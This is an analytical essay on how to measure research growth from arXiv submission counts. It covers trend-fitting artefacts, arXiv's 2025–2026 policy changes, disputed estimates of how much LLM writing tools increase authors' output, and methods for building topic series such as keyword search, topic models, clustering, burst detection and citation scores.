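In Contaldi's results, cs.CL lies 21% below its trend after November 2025, the largest shortfall of any group. Yet its growth rate hardly changed, from 21.0% in the first nine months of 2025 to 19.2% in the same months of 2026. These growth figures don't support the conclusion that research on language models dropped off just as other fields surged.

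The shortfall is measured against a problematic trend line, which rises by 44% a year because it averages very fast growth at the start of the period with much slower growth at the end. Contaldi's own search found a break in cs.CL in February 2024 that improves the score by 10 points, but this line doesn't include it. The fit is visibly poor, and the study's significance levels imply that monthly counts in cs.CL typically missed the line by about 23%, compared with 4% in mathematics.

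By a rough calculation, a slowdown in February 2024 could alone produce almost exactly the shortfall Contaldi reports. Suppose the category grew at one steady rate until then and at 20% a year since. A straight line fitted to January 2022 through November 2025 would show 44% annual growth if the earlier rate was about 68%. Ten months past the end of that fit, the hypothetical category would be about 22% below the extended line, even though its growth rate hadn't changed since February 2024.

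So growth in cs.CL did slow, but in about 2024, and the −21% figure is not evidence of a further drop in late 2025. Direct tests of language models are needed to determine whether slower growth in the literature reflects anything about their progress. The conclusion that the AI categories had no surge in 2026 does not depend on this line, because it rests on year-on-year growth, which barely changed for cs.CL and rose by only about two percentage points for cs.AI.

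Any chart that shows a gap from trend can have the same fault. Before trusting the gap, readers can check for this by comparing the trend with actual growth in the last year of the fitting period. In cs.CL, the trend was already more than twice as steep as actual growth that year.

### The record months of September and October 2026

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. On 1 October it introduced a new limit, which Boboris reports as two submissions per person per month. Contaldi had expected the limit to make only a modest difference, because most of the extra mathematics papers came from people who wrote one or two. In September, 23.5% of mathematics papers had at least one author with three or more papers that month, and the limit could have affected only those papers.

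October's total was 42,152, according to Times Higher Education, which is 52% more than in October 2025. It was also 4.4% more than in September 2026. Both months had 22 weekdays, so the difference isn't due to the length of the month, but it may be partly seasonal. In computer science, the October count was 27% above September's in 2022 and 7% above it in 2025, both larger rises than this year's 4.4% across all subjects, so the limit could have held back some papers even in a record month.

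## Separating more research from more writing and more posting

The monthly count of papers on arXiv is the product of four quantities: the number of projects researchers finish, the papers they write per project, the share of those papers they submit, and the share of submissions that moderators accept. Of these, only an increase in projects means more research. If projects grow by 5%, papers per project by 4% and the share submitted by 6%, the count rises by almost 16%, and about two-thirds of that increase comes from more writing and posting.

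### Computer scientists took up arXiv late

Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for all 82,427 papers that 63 of the most selective computer science conferences published from 2007 to 2017. The share they found rose from under 1% to 23% over that period. Even if those conferences had published the same number of papers every year, the number of their papers on arXiv would have grown more than twentyfold.

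The true share in 2017 was probably a little higher. Sutton and Gong counted only identical titles as matches. They estimated that this missed about 6% of real matches, but they searched for missed matches only among papers with similar titles and authors. According to *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, 65.7% of computer science preprints from 2008–2017 were published under the same title and 11.4% under a different one, so about 15% of the published preprints had a new title. If the same rate applied in 2017, the share could be nearer 27%.

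The share of papers on arXiv differed greatly between fields, which limits how much of the later growth can come from more posting. A conference with 65% of its papers on arXiv can raise that share to at most 100%. The first two columns of figures below come from Sutton and Gong, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Conference | On arXiv in 2017 | Posted before the conference's decision | Largest possible rise | Per year, 2017–2026 |
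|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML (machine learning) | 65% | 48% | 1.5-fold | 5% |
| ACL (language) | 46% | 9% | 2.2-fold | 9% |
| AAAI (AI in general) | 25% | 12% | 4.0-fold | 17% |
| ICRA (robotics) | 15% | 11% | 6.6-fold | 23% |
| SIGGRAPH (graphics) | 9% | 0% | 10.9-fold | 30% |

Wider posting of accepted papers can explain only a minor part of the growth in machine learning papers, which has been about 18% a year. In robotics, it could in principle explain growth of 23% a year with no additional research. Comparing growth in the two fields therefore requires accounting for this difference first.

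Analysts can correct for this by repeating the matching every year for a fixed set of conferences and dividing the category's count by the share of papers found on arXiv. If robotics papers on arXiv tripled while that share doubled, the underlying literature grew by half. Sutton and Gong published their code and data, so the main work is collecting newer proceedings. The method doesn't cover rejected papers, which authors may also have become more willing to post.

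### Anonymity rules and the date of posting

Conference rules also affect when authors post preprints. Many conferences use double-blind review, which hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other, and a preprint can reveal who the authors are. In 2017 ICML allowed preprints, while AAAI and the information retrieval conference SIGIR discouraged them during review. ACL required authors to declare preprints and rejected papers without review if they had undeclared ones, which may be why so few ACL papers in the table were posted before the decision. ACL later imposed an embargo on posting around the time of review, and dropped it in January 2024.

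Lifting an embargo temporarily raises the number of papers posted. Suppose 300 papers a month had each waited four months. Once authors stop waiting, new papers appear immediately while the delayed ones are still coming out. This adds 1,200 papers during the changeover, after which the monthly number returns to 300. The only lasting increase comes from papers that fail review and that their authors would otherwise never have posted. A temporary rise in early 2024 would make later growth look slower, and growth in arXiv's language category did slow from about February 2024. Lifting the embargo may have contributed, but nothing so far separates its effect from other causes.

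Figures for the machine learning conference ICLR suggest that these rules can affect posting. Wang et al. (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, found 178 of its 2017 submissions on arXiv but only 103 of its 2018 submissions. According to Sutton and Gong, ICLR was due to adopt double-blind review in 2018. The number on arXiv fell by 42% even though submissions to the conference had grown almost tenfold over the previous four years. It then rose to 420 in 2019.

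In the four years to 2020, authors posted 948 of the 1,158 matched papers, or 82%, before the conference announced its decisions. Early posting was already normal in machine learning, so a further shift in timing could not add much to preprint volume there. In fields where most authors still wait for a decision before posting, an analyst can check for a shift by tracking the gap between the date of a paper's first arXiv version and the conference's decision date.

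### AI-assisted writing

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how language models affect the output of papers. The team, which includes arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, used 1.2 million preprints from arXiv and nearly 900,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences).

The researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They used the differences to build a detector that estimates α, roughly the share of an abstract that looks machine-written. They counted an author as an adopter of language models from the first month in which α exceeded a threshold for one of that author's abstracts. They then compared adopters' monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had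 not adopted.

Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The smallest rise in any group was 23.7%, among arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and 89.3% on bioRxiv. One would expect this pattern if the models mainly remove the difficulty of writing in a second language.

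The data are of limited use for monitoring AI research. They exclude the core AI categories, to keep the boom in that field from distorting the result, and they end in June 2024, well before agentic tools.

### How the dating of adoption can create a rise

In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) object that this way of dating adoption would show a rise in output even if language models had no effect.

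If the detector flagged 15% of papers at random, an author who posted one paper in a month would have a 15% chance of a flag, and an author who posted four would have a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴). Authors would therefore tend to "adopt" in unusually busy months. The month before adoption would tend to be unusually quiet, because by definition it contained no flagged paper, and months with fewer papers are more likely to have no flags. If an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ and each paper has probability p of being flagged, expected output in that month is μ(1 − p), here 15% below normal.

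After adoption there is no such condition, so output returns to μ. Because the study measures everything against the month before adoption, normal output looks like an increase by a factor of 1/(1 − p), or 18% in this example. The apparent increase never fades because the baseline stays too low. On the logarithmic scale these studies use, it equals −ln(1 − p). Comparison with authors who are never flagged cannot remove it, because their months are all selected in the same way and show no jump.

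Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose average output never changed. The method found a statistically significant rise in output in 99.8% of 1,000 runs, compared with 4.9% when they assigned adoption dates at random. They then rebuilt the original study from arXiv's metadata and replaced the detector with flags that could not indicate use of a language model.

| What triggered the flag | Average coefficient after adoption | As a percentage |
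|---|---|---|
| Language-model detector, as in the original | 0.36 | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 0.37 | 45% |
| Chance | 0.30 | 35% |
| The same detector in 2020–2022, before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

Starting to use the word "data" does not cause a researcher to write 45% more papers. The placebo tests therefore show that a rise of this shape is not, on its own, evidence that language models raise output.

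They are less informative about how much of the original 36% is false, because the result depends on the share of papers flagged. When 10%, 20% and 30% of papers were flagged at random, the coefficient was 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44, respectively. The 0.30 in the table is roughly the average.

### What survives the objection

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the artefact exists but argue that it is too small to explain their result and that the placebos exaggerate it. If adopters really do write more, even a random flag will tend to fall on them and in their productive months, so the placebo estimate includes part of the real effect.

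Renault and colleagues' formula gives 0.22 for a flag on 20% of papers, but their random flags gave 0.31. Contamination by a real effect could explain the gap. So could output that varies more from month to month than it would under a Poisson distribution, which would make the artefact itself larger.

For a fairer comparison, Kusumegi and colleagues set the rate of random flags to match the detector's, 14.7% of papers. They also used methods in which unusually low output in the baseline month could not produce the result. One classified authors by their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Another added later adopters to the comparison group, so that both groups had the same artefact.

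| Method | Estimated rise in adopters' output on arXiv |
|---|---|
| Original study | 36% |
| Excess over random flags at the same rate | 13%, or 20% with a stricter detector |
| First half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17%, or 25% with a stricter detector |
| Comparison group that includes later adopters | 7% |

When the team repeated the comparison of 2022 with 2024 on data from before ChatGPT, the result was about zero. But the comparison has no control group, and the earlier period included the pandemic, when arXiv's counts were unusual. The 7% estimate is deliberately low because some authors in its comparison group were also starting to use language models.

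The reply makes a good case that the association is real, but all the new estimates are well below 36%. Kusumegi and colleagues say they are defending the association's existence and direction, not a particular size, and that none of their estimates is causal. Someone about to have a productive year may be more likely to try a new tool. Until someone settles that, 7% to 25% is a reasonable working range for the tools of early 2024, outside the core AI categories.

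The effect on the total is the gain among adopters multiplied by the share of papers they would have written anyway. If that share is half, a gain of 7% to 25% adds 4% to 13% to the total, spread over the years in which they took up the tools. An increase at the low end would barely show in a monthly series, which fits the slow, steady growth outside computer science until late 2025. A gain of 36% would have added 18% and should have been visible.

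An analyst can look for the effect by following a fixed group of authors, such as everyone who posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. Newcomers cannot raise the group's output, and selecting members by their papers from before ChatGPT requires no AI-text detector. But the group will age, and members who leave research will lower its output, so it needs to be compared with an earlier group followed for the same number of years.

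### Thin and split papers

arXiv blames part of the recent increase on papers that contain little. In the statement that Gault quotes, it reports more "thin papers of narrow scope", more "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles, and a marked increase in dense papers written by AI. Boboris writes that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that moderators restrained the few who were well above it. The submissions of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers.

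arXiv gives no count of thin papers, so their number has to come from indirect evidence. Higher average output per author supplied only 18% of the recent growth in mathematics, so splitting can account for less than a fifth of it. This is not a firm upper limit on thin papers in general, because a newcomer who posts a single thin paper doesn't raise the average.

Moderators also remove some of these papers before anyone can count them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that rejection rates had risen, and that the number of papers held for closer review had risen even faster. arXiv has tools for finding suspect papers, but Sigurðsson says they quickly become outdated because AI systems improve and authors adapt.

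Writing quality is no longer much help in telling strong papers from weak ones. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. A filter that kept only papers with complex writing would therefore now tend to keep the weaker AI-assisted papers.

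A more promising check for splitting is to group papers that have the same authors, very similar abstracts, and posting dates within about two months of each other, then count each group once. This will wrongly merge some genuine companion papers. Applying the same rule to papers from 2019 gives a baseline for how often that happens, and only an increase from that baseline would suggest more splitting.

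### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

arXiv made four changes in twelve months, and each can bend the series.

| Start | Rule | Expected effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | In computer science, review articles and position papers must first pass peer review at a journal or conference | Lower in computer science, especially for topics with many surveys |
| 21 January 2026 | People new to a section need an endorsement from an established author in the field | Fewer or later first papers |
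| May 2026 | Unchecked AI output can bring a one-year suspension | Small directly, with an unknown deterrent effect |
| 1 October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers per calendar month | Fewer papers from the most frequent submitters |

When it announced the rule on reviews, arXiv said that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write" (quoted by HKUST Library). Such papers had never been an official content type, as The Decoder points out, and moderators had accepted them at their discretion. arXiv said it might extend the rule to other fields if they had similar problems.

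This rule delays some papers and keeps others off arXiv. A survey that would have appeared in November 2025 may now appear the following summer, after a journal has accepted it. Computer science counts should therefore fall at first and then partly recover, and an analyst could mistake the recovery for renewed growth. Counting papers with "survey", "review" or "position" in the title separately would show most of the effect. For a series that crosses October 2025, excluding those papers from every year is safer.

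The suspensions require what Sigurðsson calls "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that do not exist or an instruction from the model to fill in real experimental numbers. Many suspended authors will have to get papers, typically three, through peer review before they can post to arXiv again. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson describes the policy as enforcing existing standards. Without a published number of suspensions, any estimate of the policy's effect on the preprint count is a guess.

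An analyst could add a step to the trend model at each of these dates, but four steps in one year probably can't be estimated separately. Comparisons between groups are more useful. The rule on reviews covers only computer science, so surveys in statistics can serve as a control. The endorsement rule should reduce the share of papers by first-time authors and leave established authors' output unchanged.

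### Why the two-paper limit didn't visibly reduce volume

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, which makes the record total in October 2026, the limit's first month, less surprising. It covers all categories together and counts rejected papers, but a paper that one co-author submits does not use up the others' allowances, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians. Four people who write together can still post eight papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round the limit this way.

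Most authors had too few papers for the limit to affect them. In mathematics, it could affect only the quarter or so of papers with at least one author who had three or more that month. If each of those people had exactly three papers and submitted them all personally, the limit would have stopped one in three, or about 8% of all mathematics papers. Authors with more papers would lose a larger fraction, while coauthors who took turns submitting would lose less. An effect of this size would be hard to see in a series that grew by about half in a year and usually rises from September to October.

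The limit may also have reduced rejected submissions, which don't appear in the public count, more than accepted ones. If frequent submitters now send only their two best papers, moderators have less to read but the public count hardly changes. Some of the most prolific submitters were probably already restricted, because Gault reports that moderators could limit individual authors before October, and a separate limit of three active submissions at a time dates from 2024.

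Avasthi objects that arXiv is letting its volunteers' spare hours determine how much science enters the record. If the limit constrained most authors, the preprint count would come to measure moderation capacity instead of research output. October's total suggests that this has not happened.

The submitters' names in arXiv's bulk metadata could show the limit's effect. If it works as written, submitters with three or more new papers should almost disappear from October. But if authors with three or more papers remain as common as before, their co-authors are taking turns submitting.

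### Corrections for an inflated count

A rough estimate for machine learning starts with growth of 18% a year and deducts the effects of more posting and AI writing tools. If coverage of accepted papers rose at its maximum rate, it accounts for 5% a year. If half of all output comes from people who adopted AI writing tools between late 2022 and mid-2026, and each increased their output by 25%, the tools account for a little over 3% a year. About 9% annual growth remains. Both deductions are on the high side for the causes they cover, but they leave out the splitting of work into more papers, newly posted rejected papers and whatever agentic tools have added. Half or more of the growth could be an increase in research, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

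Instead of subtracting each cause, an analyst can count something that is harder to inflate.

| Measure | What it helps to remove | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | Unreviewed and very weak work | Follows the size of conferences, and arrives late |
| Distinct authors | Higher output per person | Rises with longer author lists and with newcomers |
| Papers later cited | Papers nobody uses | Needs years of waiting, and citation habits change |
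| Topic shares | Inflation common to all topics | Fails when inflation differs between topics |

Counting **accepted conference papers** leaves out most submissions, since selective computer science conferences typically accept 10% to 30%. But organisers choose how many papers to accept, so if a conference doubles its programme, the count of its papers doubles even if the amount of research hasn't changed. Many good papers are also rejected several times before they are accepted, and each rejection delays them by months. Matching accepted papers to arXiv by exact title would miss perhaps 15% of them, and the count would also leave out work that companies post without submitting it anywhere.

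**Counting distinct authors** instead of papers removes much of the recent surge in mathematics, where the number of authors has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. However, the count doesn't distinguish newly trained mathematicians from people who were able to write a first paper because of an AI system. It also rises when someone adds a colleague's name to a paper, even if no additional work was done. People who share a name are counted as one author, and this undercount gets worse as the archive grows because more people then have the same name.

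A count of later-cited papers needs a citation threshold that rises with the average number of citations per paper. A fixed threshold, such as five citations within two years, becomes easier to pass when there are more papers to do the citing. AI tools may make it easier still for recent papers, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cited documents that were on average 0.38 years younger. Counting the most-cited 10% of each month's papers doesn't help, because that count is always a tenth of the total. Even with a rising threshold, papers from the last two years can't be counted yet.

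Tracking each topic's share of preprints corrects for inflated paper counts only if the inflation is equal across topics. If AI tools increase the number of papers by 25% in one small topic and 10% in the rest, that topic's share rises by almost 14% with no change in research. This could easily happen, since the gains from AI tools differ by field and by authors' first language. arXiv's rule on review articles also lowers the share of any topic that used to attract many surveys.

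Topic shares are the best starting point for judging the direction of AI research because they need no external data and are available immediately. Calculating them with and without surveys, and again by counting distinct authors instead of papers, reveals the two most likely distortions. A topic whose share rises on all of these measures is probably attracting more researchers. If its share rises only in the raw paper count, the analyst should check who is posting the papers before calling it a change in direction.

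## Building topic series from words and citations

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, report two counts of papers on language models at five leading AI conferences in 2025, 1,296 and 3,720. Both counts come from the same collection of papers and differ only in how the researchers matched papers to the topic. Any topic's share of the total likewise depends on how researchers decide which papers belong to it.

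### Keyword search

The simplest method is to list the words that mark a topic, search titles and abstracts for them, and count the matching papers in each period. Anyone with arXiv's bulk metadata can repeat the count and get the same result. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published keyword counts for arXiv papers in 2017. *Deep Learning in Mining Biological Data* (2020) reports a count of software names in about 2,000 arXiv papers from March 2017, in which the top six were TensorFlow, PyTorch, Caffe, Keras, Torch and Theano. A search for "torch" that ignores word boundaries would overcount Torch, because it would also find every mention of PyTorch.

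*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) is a better-known early example. The magazine MIT Technology Review downloaded every abstract in arXiv's artificial intelligence category (cs.AI) up to 18 November 2018 and tracked how often words appeared. Among the hundred most common words, words such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most, while words such as "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. Hao interpreted this as a shift from hand-written rules to machine learning.

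That fits the history of the field, but cs.AI was an odd choice for tracking the rise of neural networks. An undated analysis of arXiv papers up to 2017 by the British innovation foundation Nesta found that cs.AI was not among the categories where deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) was common. Papers there tended to use older symbolic and probabilistic methods. Hao's charts may therefore show neural networks arriving later than they did in vision or language research.

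Keyword searches also find papers unrelated to the topic. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) counts arXiv papers that mention particular optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network during training. It counts 119 mentions of one optimizer, Adam, in 2020, but also seven from 2011 to 2013, before the paper that introduced Adam appeared in December 2014. Those seven papers must have used the word for something else, unless their authors added it when revising the abstracts. A few stray matches hardly affect the 2020 count, but they matter more in 2015, Adam's first full year, when the search found only seven papers. If stray matches continued at two or three a year, about a third of those seven were false. Searching the years before a method existed is an easy way to estimate this error.

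The opposite error is to miss papers that use a different word. *D3* (2022), a study of computer science metadata, reports that 64 papers at the 2021 ACL language conference mention "transformers" in their abstracts and 90 mention "bert". BERT is a language model built on the transformer, so all 90 belong to the topic. A search for "transformers" alone would find 64 of at least 90 relevant papers, or 64 of 154 if no abstract contains both words.

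Vocabulary also changes as a topic grows. Eger, Leiter and colleagues (2023) found that the share of arXiv's language and machine learning papers mentioning ChatGPT peaked at about 6% in late March 2023 and then fell, while the share mentioning large language models rose to almost 12% in late May. Tracking only ChatGPT would have suggested that interest was fading, when researchers may have switched to a more general term. The May peak was partly seasonal, because final versions of ACL papers were due that week.

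### Extracted phrases and a controlled vocabulary

Khanbayov and Kurban used software to generate candidate topic words. Their dataset, published in June 2026, covers 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at ACL, the computer vision conference CVPR, and the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It excludes workshops, where new topics often appear first.

Their software, KeyBERT, turns each document and each candidate phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then ranks the phrases by their cosine similarity to the document:

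similarity = (p · d) / (|p| |d|)

Here p is the phrase's embedding and d is the document's, and the value is 1 when they point in the same direction. Another step avoids phrases that closely resemble ones already chosen, so that "diffusion model" and "image diffusion model" don't take up two places. Finally, the researchers match the phrases to a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list that groups different wordings of a topic under one label.

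The resulting labels are easy to read, and they help when communities describe their work differently. Authors at ACL tend to name a task, such as named entity recognition, while authors at ICML tend to name a method, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The main weakness is the list of terms, because any variant that nobody merges becomes a separate topic.

This happened in the study's ranking of topics, which lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately. The singular scores 0.69 for average yearly volume and the plural 0.50, both behind reinforcement learning at 1.00. Merging the two labels would put the topic first, unless many papers carry both.

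### How the label changes the answer

The table shows the study's counts for 2025, with shares calculated from its total of 19,800 papers.

| Topic and matching rule | Papers in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The single label "large language models" | 1,296 | 6.5% |
| Any extracted phrase containing "language model" | 3,720 | 18.8% |
| The single label "reinforcement learning" | 595 | 3.0% |
| Reinforcement learning and its sub-topics | 1,202 | 6.1% |

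The phrase match also picks up papers on vision-language models, which handle images as well as text, and on small language models. An analyst may want to include these papers, but the series then covers a different topic from large language models.

Comparisons between topics can mislead if one label is broad and the other narrow. Language models lead reinforcement learning by a factor of 2.2 if both labels are narrow and 3.1 if both are broad. The factor rises to 6.3 if only the language model label is broad, and falls to 1.1 if only the reinforcement learning label is broad. A chart should use labels of similar breadth, and ideally show both the narrow and broad versions.

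The reinforcement learning family also shows why growth in a count can mislead. It grew from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, or 8.7-fold, and Khanbayov and Kurban present it as a case of steady growth. But the total grew 8.1-fold over the same years:

- 2017: 138 / 2,445 = 5.6%
- 2025: 1,202 / 19,800 = 6.1%

The topic grew by 31% a year and the conferences by 30%, so nearly all of the topic's growth came from the expansion of the conferences. There could have been a dip and a recovery between the two endpoints, which would matter because the researchers suggest that work on language models recently gave reinforcement learning a second wave.

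The total may also be wrong. It includes 4,547 ACL papers for 2025, which looks high for a conference's main track. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has only 4,730 papers for six language and speech conferences combined, including ACL, though its data for that year seem incomplete. If we exclude ACL and assume that none of the reinforcement learning papers appeared there, the topic's share rises from 6.6% in 2017 to 7.9% in 2025, still far less than an 8.7-fold rise suggests.

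### Topic models and clusters

Some methods need no word list. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most widely used topic model, the analyst chooses the number of topics, and the algorithm identifies each topic as a group of words that tend to occur together. It then describes each paper as a mixture of topics, such as 70% one and 30% another. Nesta's best model had 100 topics, two of which concerned neural networks and deep learning. Nesta counted a paper as deep learning if the model gave either topic a probability above 10%.

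With a threshold that low, a paper on hospital scheduling that uses a small neural network counts as much as one that introduces a new kind of network. Nesta knew that the settings mattered, so it ran the analysis four times, using two algorithms with two sets of settings each. It found some deep learning content in 10,674 of 116,730 papers, or 9%, and in almost 20% of those from 2017. It had also dropped about a tenth of all papers because it couldn't match them to a record in a publication database. This probably removed more of the newest preprints than of older ones.

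Nesta considers topic models more robust and precise than keyword searches. Khanbayov and Kurban cite earlier work that found keyword methods handle differences in terminology better. Both can be right, since Nesta meant a search for a single phrase such as "deep learning", which is much cruder than a controlled vocabulary.

For a monitor that runs year after year, instability is the bigger problem. When an analyst adds new papers and refits the model, the groups of words shift and the counts for past years change with them. Keeping the old model avoids this, but that model has no group for a subject that didn't exist when it was fitted.

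Clustering sorts whole papers by similarity. Xue and colleagues embedded the titles and abstracts of 104,482 papers from 22 conferences, compressed the embeddings, and used the HDBSCAN algorithm to find dense groups. It found more than 300, and a language model then named each one. This method can group papers that describe the same subject in different words. But it puts each paper in at most one cluster, so a paper that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model can't count towards both topics. HDBSCAN also leaves isolated papers out of every cluster, and the first few papers on a new subject are likely to be isolated.

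Clustering can't repair gaps in the data either. For a group of five machine learning conferences, the collection has 264 papers from 2020 and 4,703 from 2021. Khanbayov and Kurban count 3,665 papers in 2020 at just three of those conferences, so most of that year's papers must be missing. A topic common at these conferences would therefore appear to grow sharply in 2021. The collection also shrinks from 20,944 papers in 2023 to 18,145 in 2025, so a topic with a constant share would appear to decline by 7% a year on the study's two-year growth measure.

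### Labels from a language model

Xue and colleagues chose clustering partly because language models had trouble assigning topics consistently across a large collection. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) do use a language model in *Paper Espresso*. By April 2026, their system had processed 13,388 arXiv papers over 35 months. Google's Gemini model processes each paper's title and abstract, plus the full text where available, and generates two or three free-form topic labels. Once a month, the system merges the hundreds of labels into about 20 groups.

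Free labels can include a new term as soon as authors start using it. The system also extracts technical keywords that show changes within a topic. In mid-2024, about a quarter of its reinforcement learning papers mentioned RLHF, a way of training models on human preferences. By early 2025, about 65% of them mentioned GRPO, a newer training method used to improve reasoning.

The merging is less reliable. The paper's example combines "Multimodal LLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" into one group, but its list of the largest merged topics includes them separately, with 1,345 and 1,598 papers. If the boundary between two groups moves from one month to the next, a topic can grow or shrink without any change in the papers.

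Du and colleagues also report that new topics keep appearing, at up to 408 a month, and conclude that AI research is broadening. It is unclear what they counted. One table lists 40,565 distinct detailed topics and 6,673 broad ones, but 40,565 is about the total number of labels, including repeats, on 13,388 papers with an average of 3.03 labels each. The 6,673 are therefore probably the distinct detailed labels, as they state elsewhere in the paper. These labels include different names for the same thing, such as "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models", so some of the new topics are only new names for existing ones.

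### A feed chosen by votes

Paper Espresso takes its papers from Hugging Face Daily Papers, a feed where users vote for preprints they find notable. The feed covers only 2–3% of arXiv and isn't an even sample of it. Du and colleagues point out that the number of papers in the feed rises and falls with arXiv's total, but that doesn't show that the feed has the same mix of topics as arXiv.

If a topic makes up 5% of new AI papers and its papers are twice as likely as others to enter the feed, it will make up 9.5% of the feed (0.10 / 1.05). If users did not favor the topic a year earlier, its share of the feed will have almost doubled while its share of research stayed the same. Voters do seem to have preferences. Papers with the most unusual combinations of topics received twice the median number of votes, and papers on agents that operate a computer received a median of 38 votes, against 14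 overall.

The feed therefore measures attention more than effort. It could be useful alongside a full count, because dividing a topic's share of the feed by its share of arXiv would show how much attention its papers get relative to their number.

In the system's results, the typical topic also takes eight months to reach its peak share and then loses half of it within one month. Small paper counts could produce much of this pattern, because the analysis includes topics with as few as 15 papers in 35 months. Such a topic peaks whenever two or three papers happen to appear in the same month, and its share will usually fall by half or more the next month.

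### Checking the labels by hand

The best test of any of these methods is to read a sample. Suppose a method assigns 1,000 of 10,000 papers to a topic. The analyst reads 100 of the 1,000 and finds that 90 belong, then reads 200 of the other 9,000 and finds four that the method missed. That suggests 900 correct matches and 180 missed papers, so the true total is about 1,080.

The estimate of missed papers is imprecise. Finding four in a sample of 200 is consistent with about 50 to 450 missed papers overall, and narrowing that range means reading many more abstracts. But a constant error rate does little harm to a trend, so it makes sense to split the reading between an early year and a late one to check whether the rate has changed.

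### Finding bursts

Once a term has a series, the analyst may want to know when its use took off. A simple threshold will flag many short flurries that mean nothing, because a term appears unevenly even in quiet times. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, developed a widely used method for identifying when a term takes off while trying to organise a large archive of email.

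In its simplest form, Kleinberg's method assumes that a term is always in one of two states, low or high, each with its own typical rate of arrival. Every gap between two papers has a cost that depends on the assumed state:

cost of a gap = αx − ln α

Here x is the length of the gap in days and α is the number of papers per day in that state. Each change of state adds a penalty, and the method picks the sequence of states with the lowest total penalty.

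Suppose papers arrive every ten days on average in the low state and every two days in the high state. A one-day gap adds 1.2 fewer penalty points in the high state, while a ten-day gap adds 2.4 fewer in the low state. If the chance of a switch is 5%, each switch adds 2.9 points, so a burst that begins and ends adds 5.9. Four one-day gaps in a row reduce the penalty by only 4.8 points, so they don't count as a burst, but five reduce it by 6.0 and do. Raising the switching penalty makes the method slower to detect bursts but less likely to mistake chance clusters of papers for them.

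Vasan and West (2018), in *Measuring scientific buzz*, applied Kleinberg's method to the keywords that authors chose for AI papers from 1990 to 2016. The strongest burst by far was "neural networks", from 1991 to 2000. Later bursts included "extreme learning machine" and "particle swarm optimization", neither of which is central to AI today, so a burst does not guarantee that a technique will last.

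Nearly 80% of new keywords in Vasan and West's data did not last past their first year, and only about 9% appeared in more than four papers. Some of the short-lived keywords were probably unusual spellings of existing terms, since Vasan and West did little merging. Still, a monitor that reported every new keyword would mostly report noise. For their burst analysis, they kept only keywords with at least 20 papers, which removes most of that noise but delays detection of a topic until it has 20 papers.

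### Scoring papers by their early citations

Word counts give equal weight to a paper that changes the field and one that nobody reads. Total citations don't solve this for recent work, because older papers have had longer to collect them. Eger, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Research Trends From Arxiv*, therefore used a normalised citation score, an idea they took from the physicist Mark Newman:

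z = (c − m) / s

Here c is the paper's citation count, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of citation counts for papers posted within ten days of it. A score of 3 means the paper's citation count is three standard deviations above the average for its age.

They scored about 4,800 papers from arXiv's language category (cs.CL) and 12,400 from its machine learning category (cs.LG), all posted between June 2017 and December 2018, and ignored any with fewer than four citations. One of the researchers then read the abstracts of the top 100 in each category and labelled their tasks, methods and goals, which the team used to forecast the leading topics. These were the three highest scores in cs.CL at the end of 2018:

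| Paper | Citations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit emotions shared task (IEST) | 18 | 13.0 |
| BERT | 20 | 12.0 |
| Deep contextualized word representations | 261 | 11.2 |

BERT's high rank is a success for the method. The model had appeared only in October 2018, and a ranking by total citations would have put it far behind the paper with 261 citations. Less than three years later, it was in the abstracts of 90 papers at a single conference.

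The paper in first place describes a shared task, and its rank is not evidence of a growing research topic. In a shared task, organisers publish a problem and a dataset, and research teams compete to build the best system. Each team writes a short paper about its system and normally cites the organisers' description of the task. Eighteen citations in a few months can therefore mean that about eighteen teams entered, not that other researchers are taking up the idea. Most of these citations appear at about the same time and stop when the competition is over.

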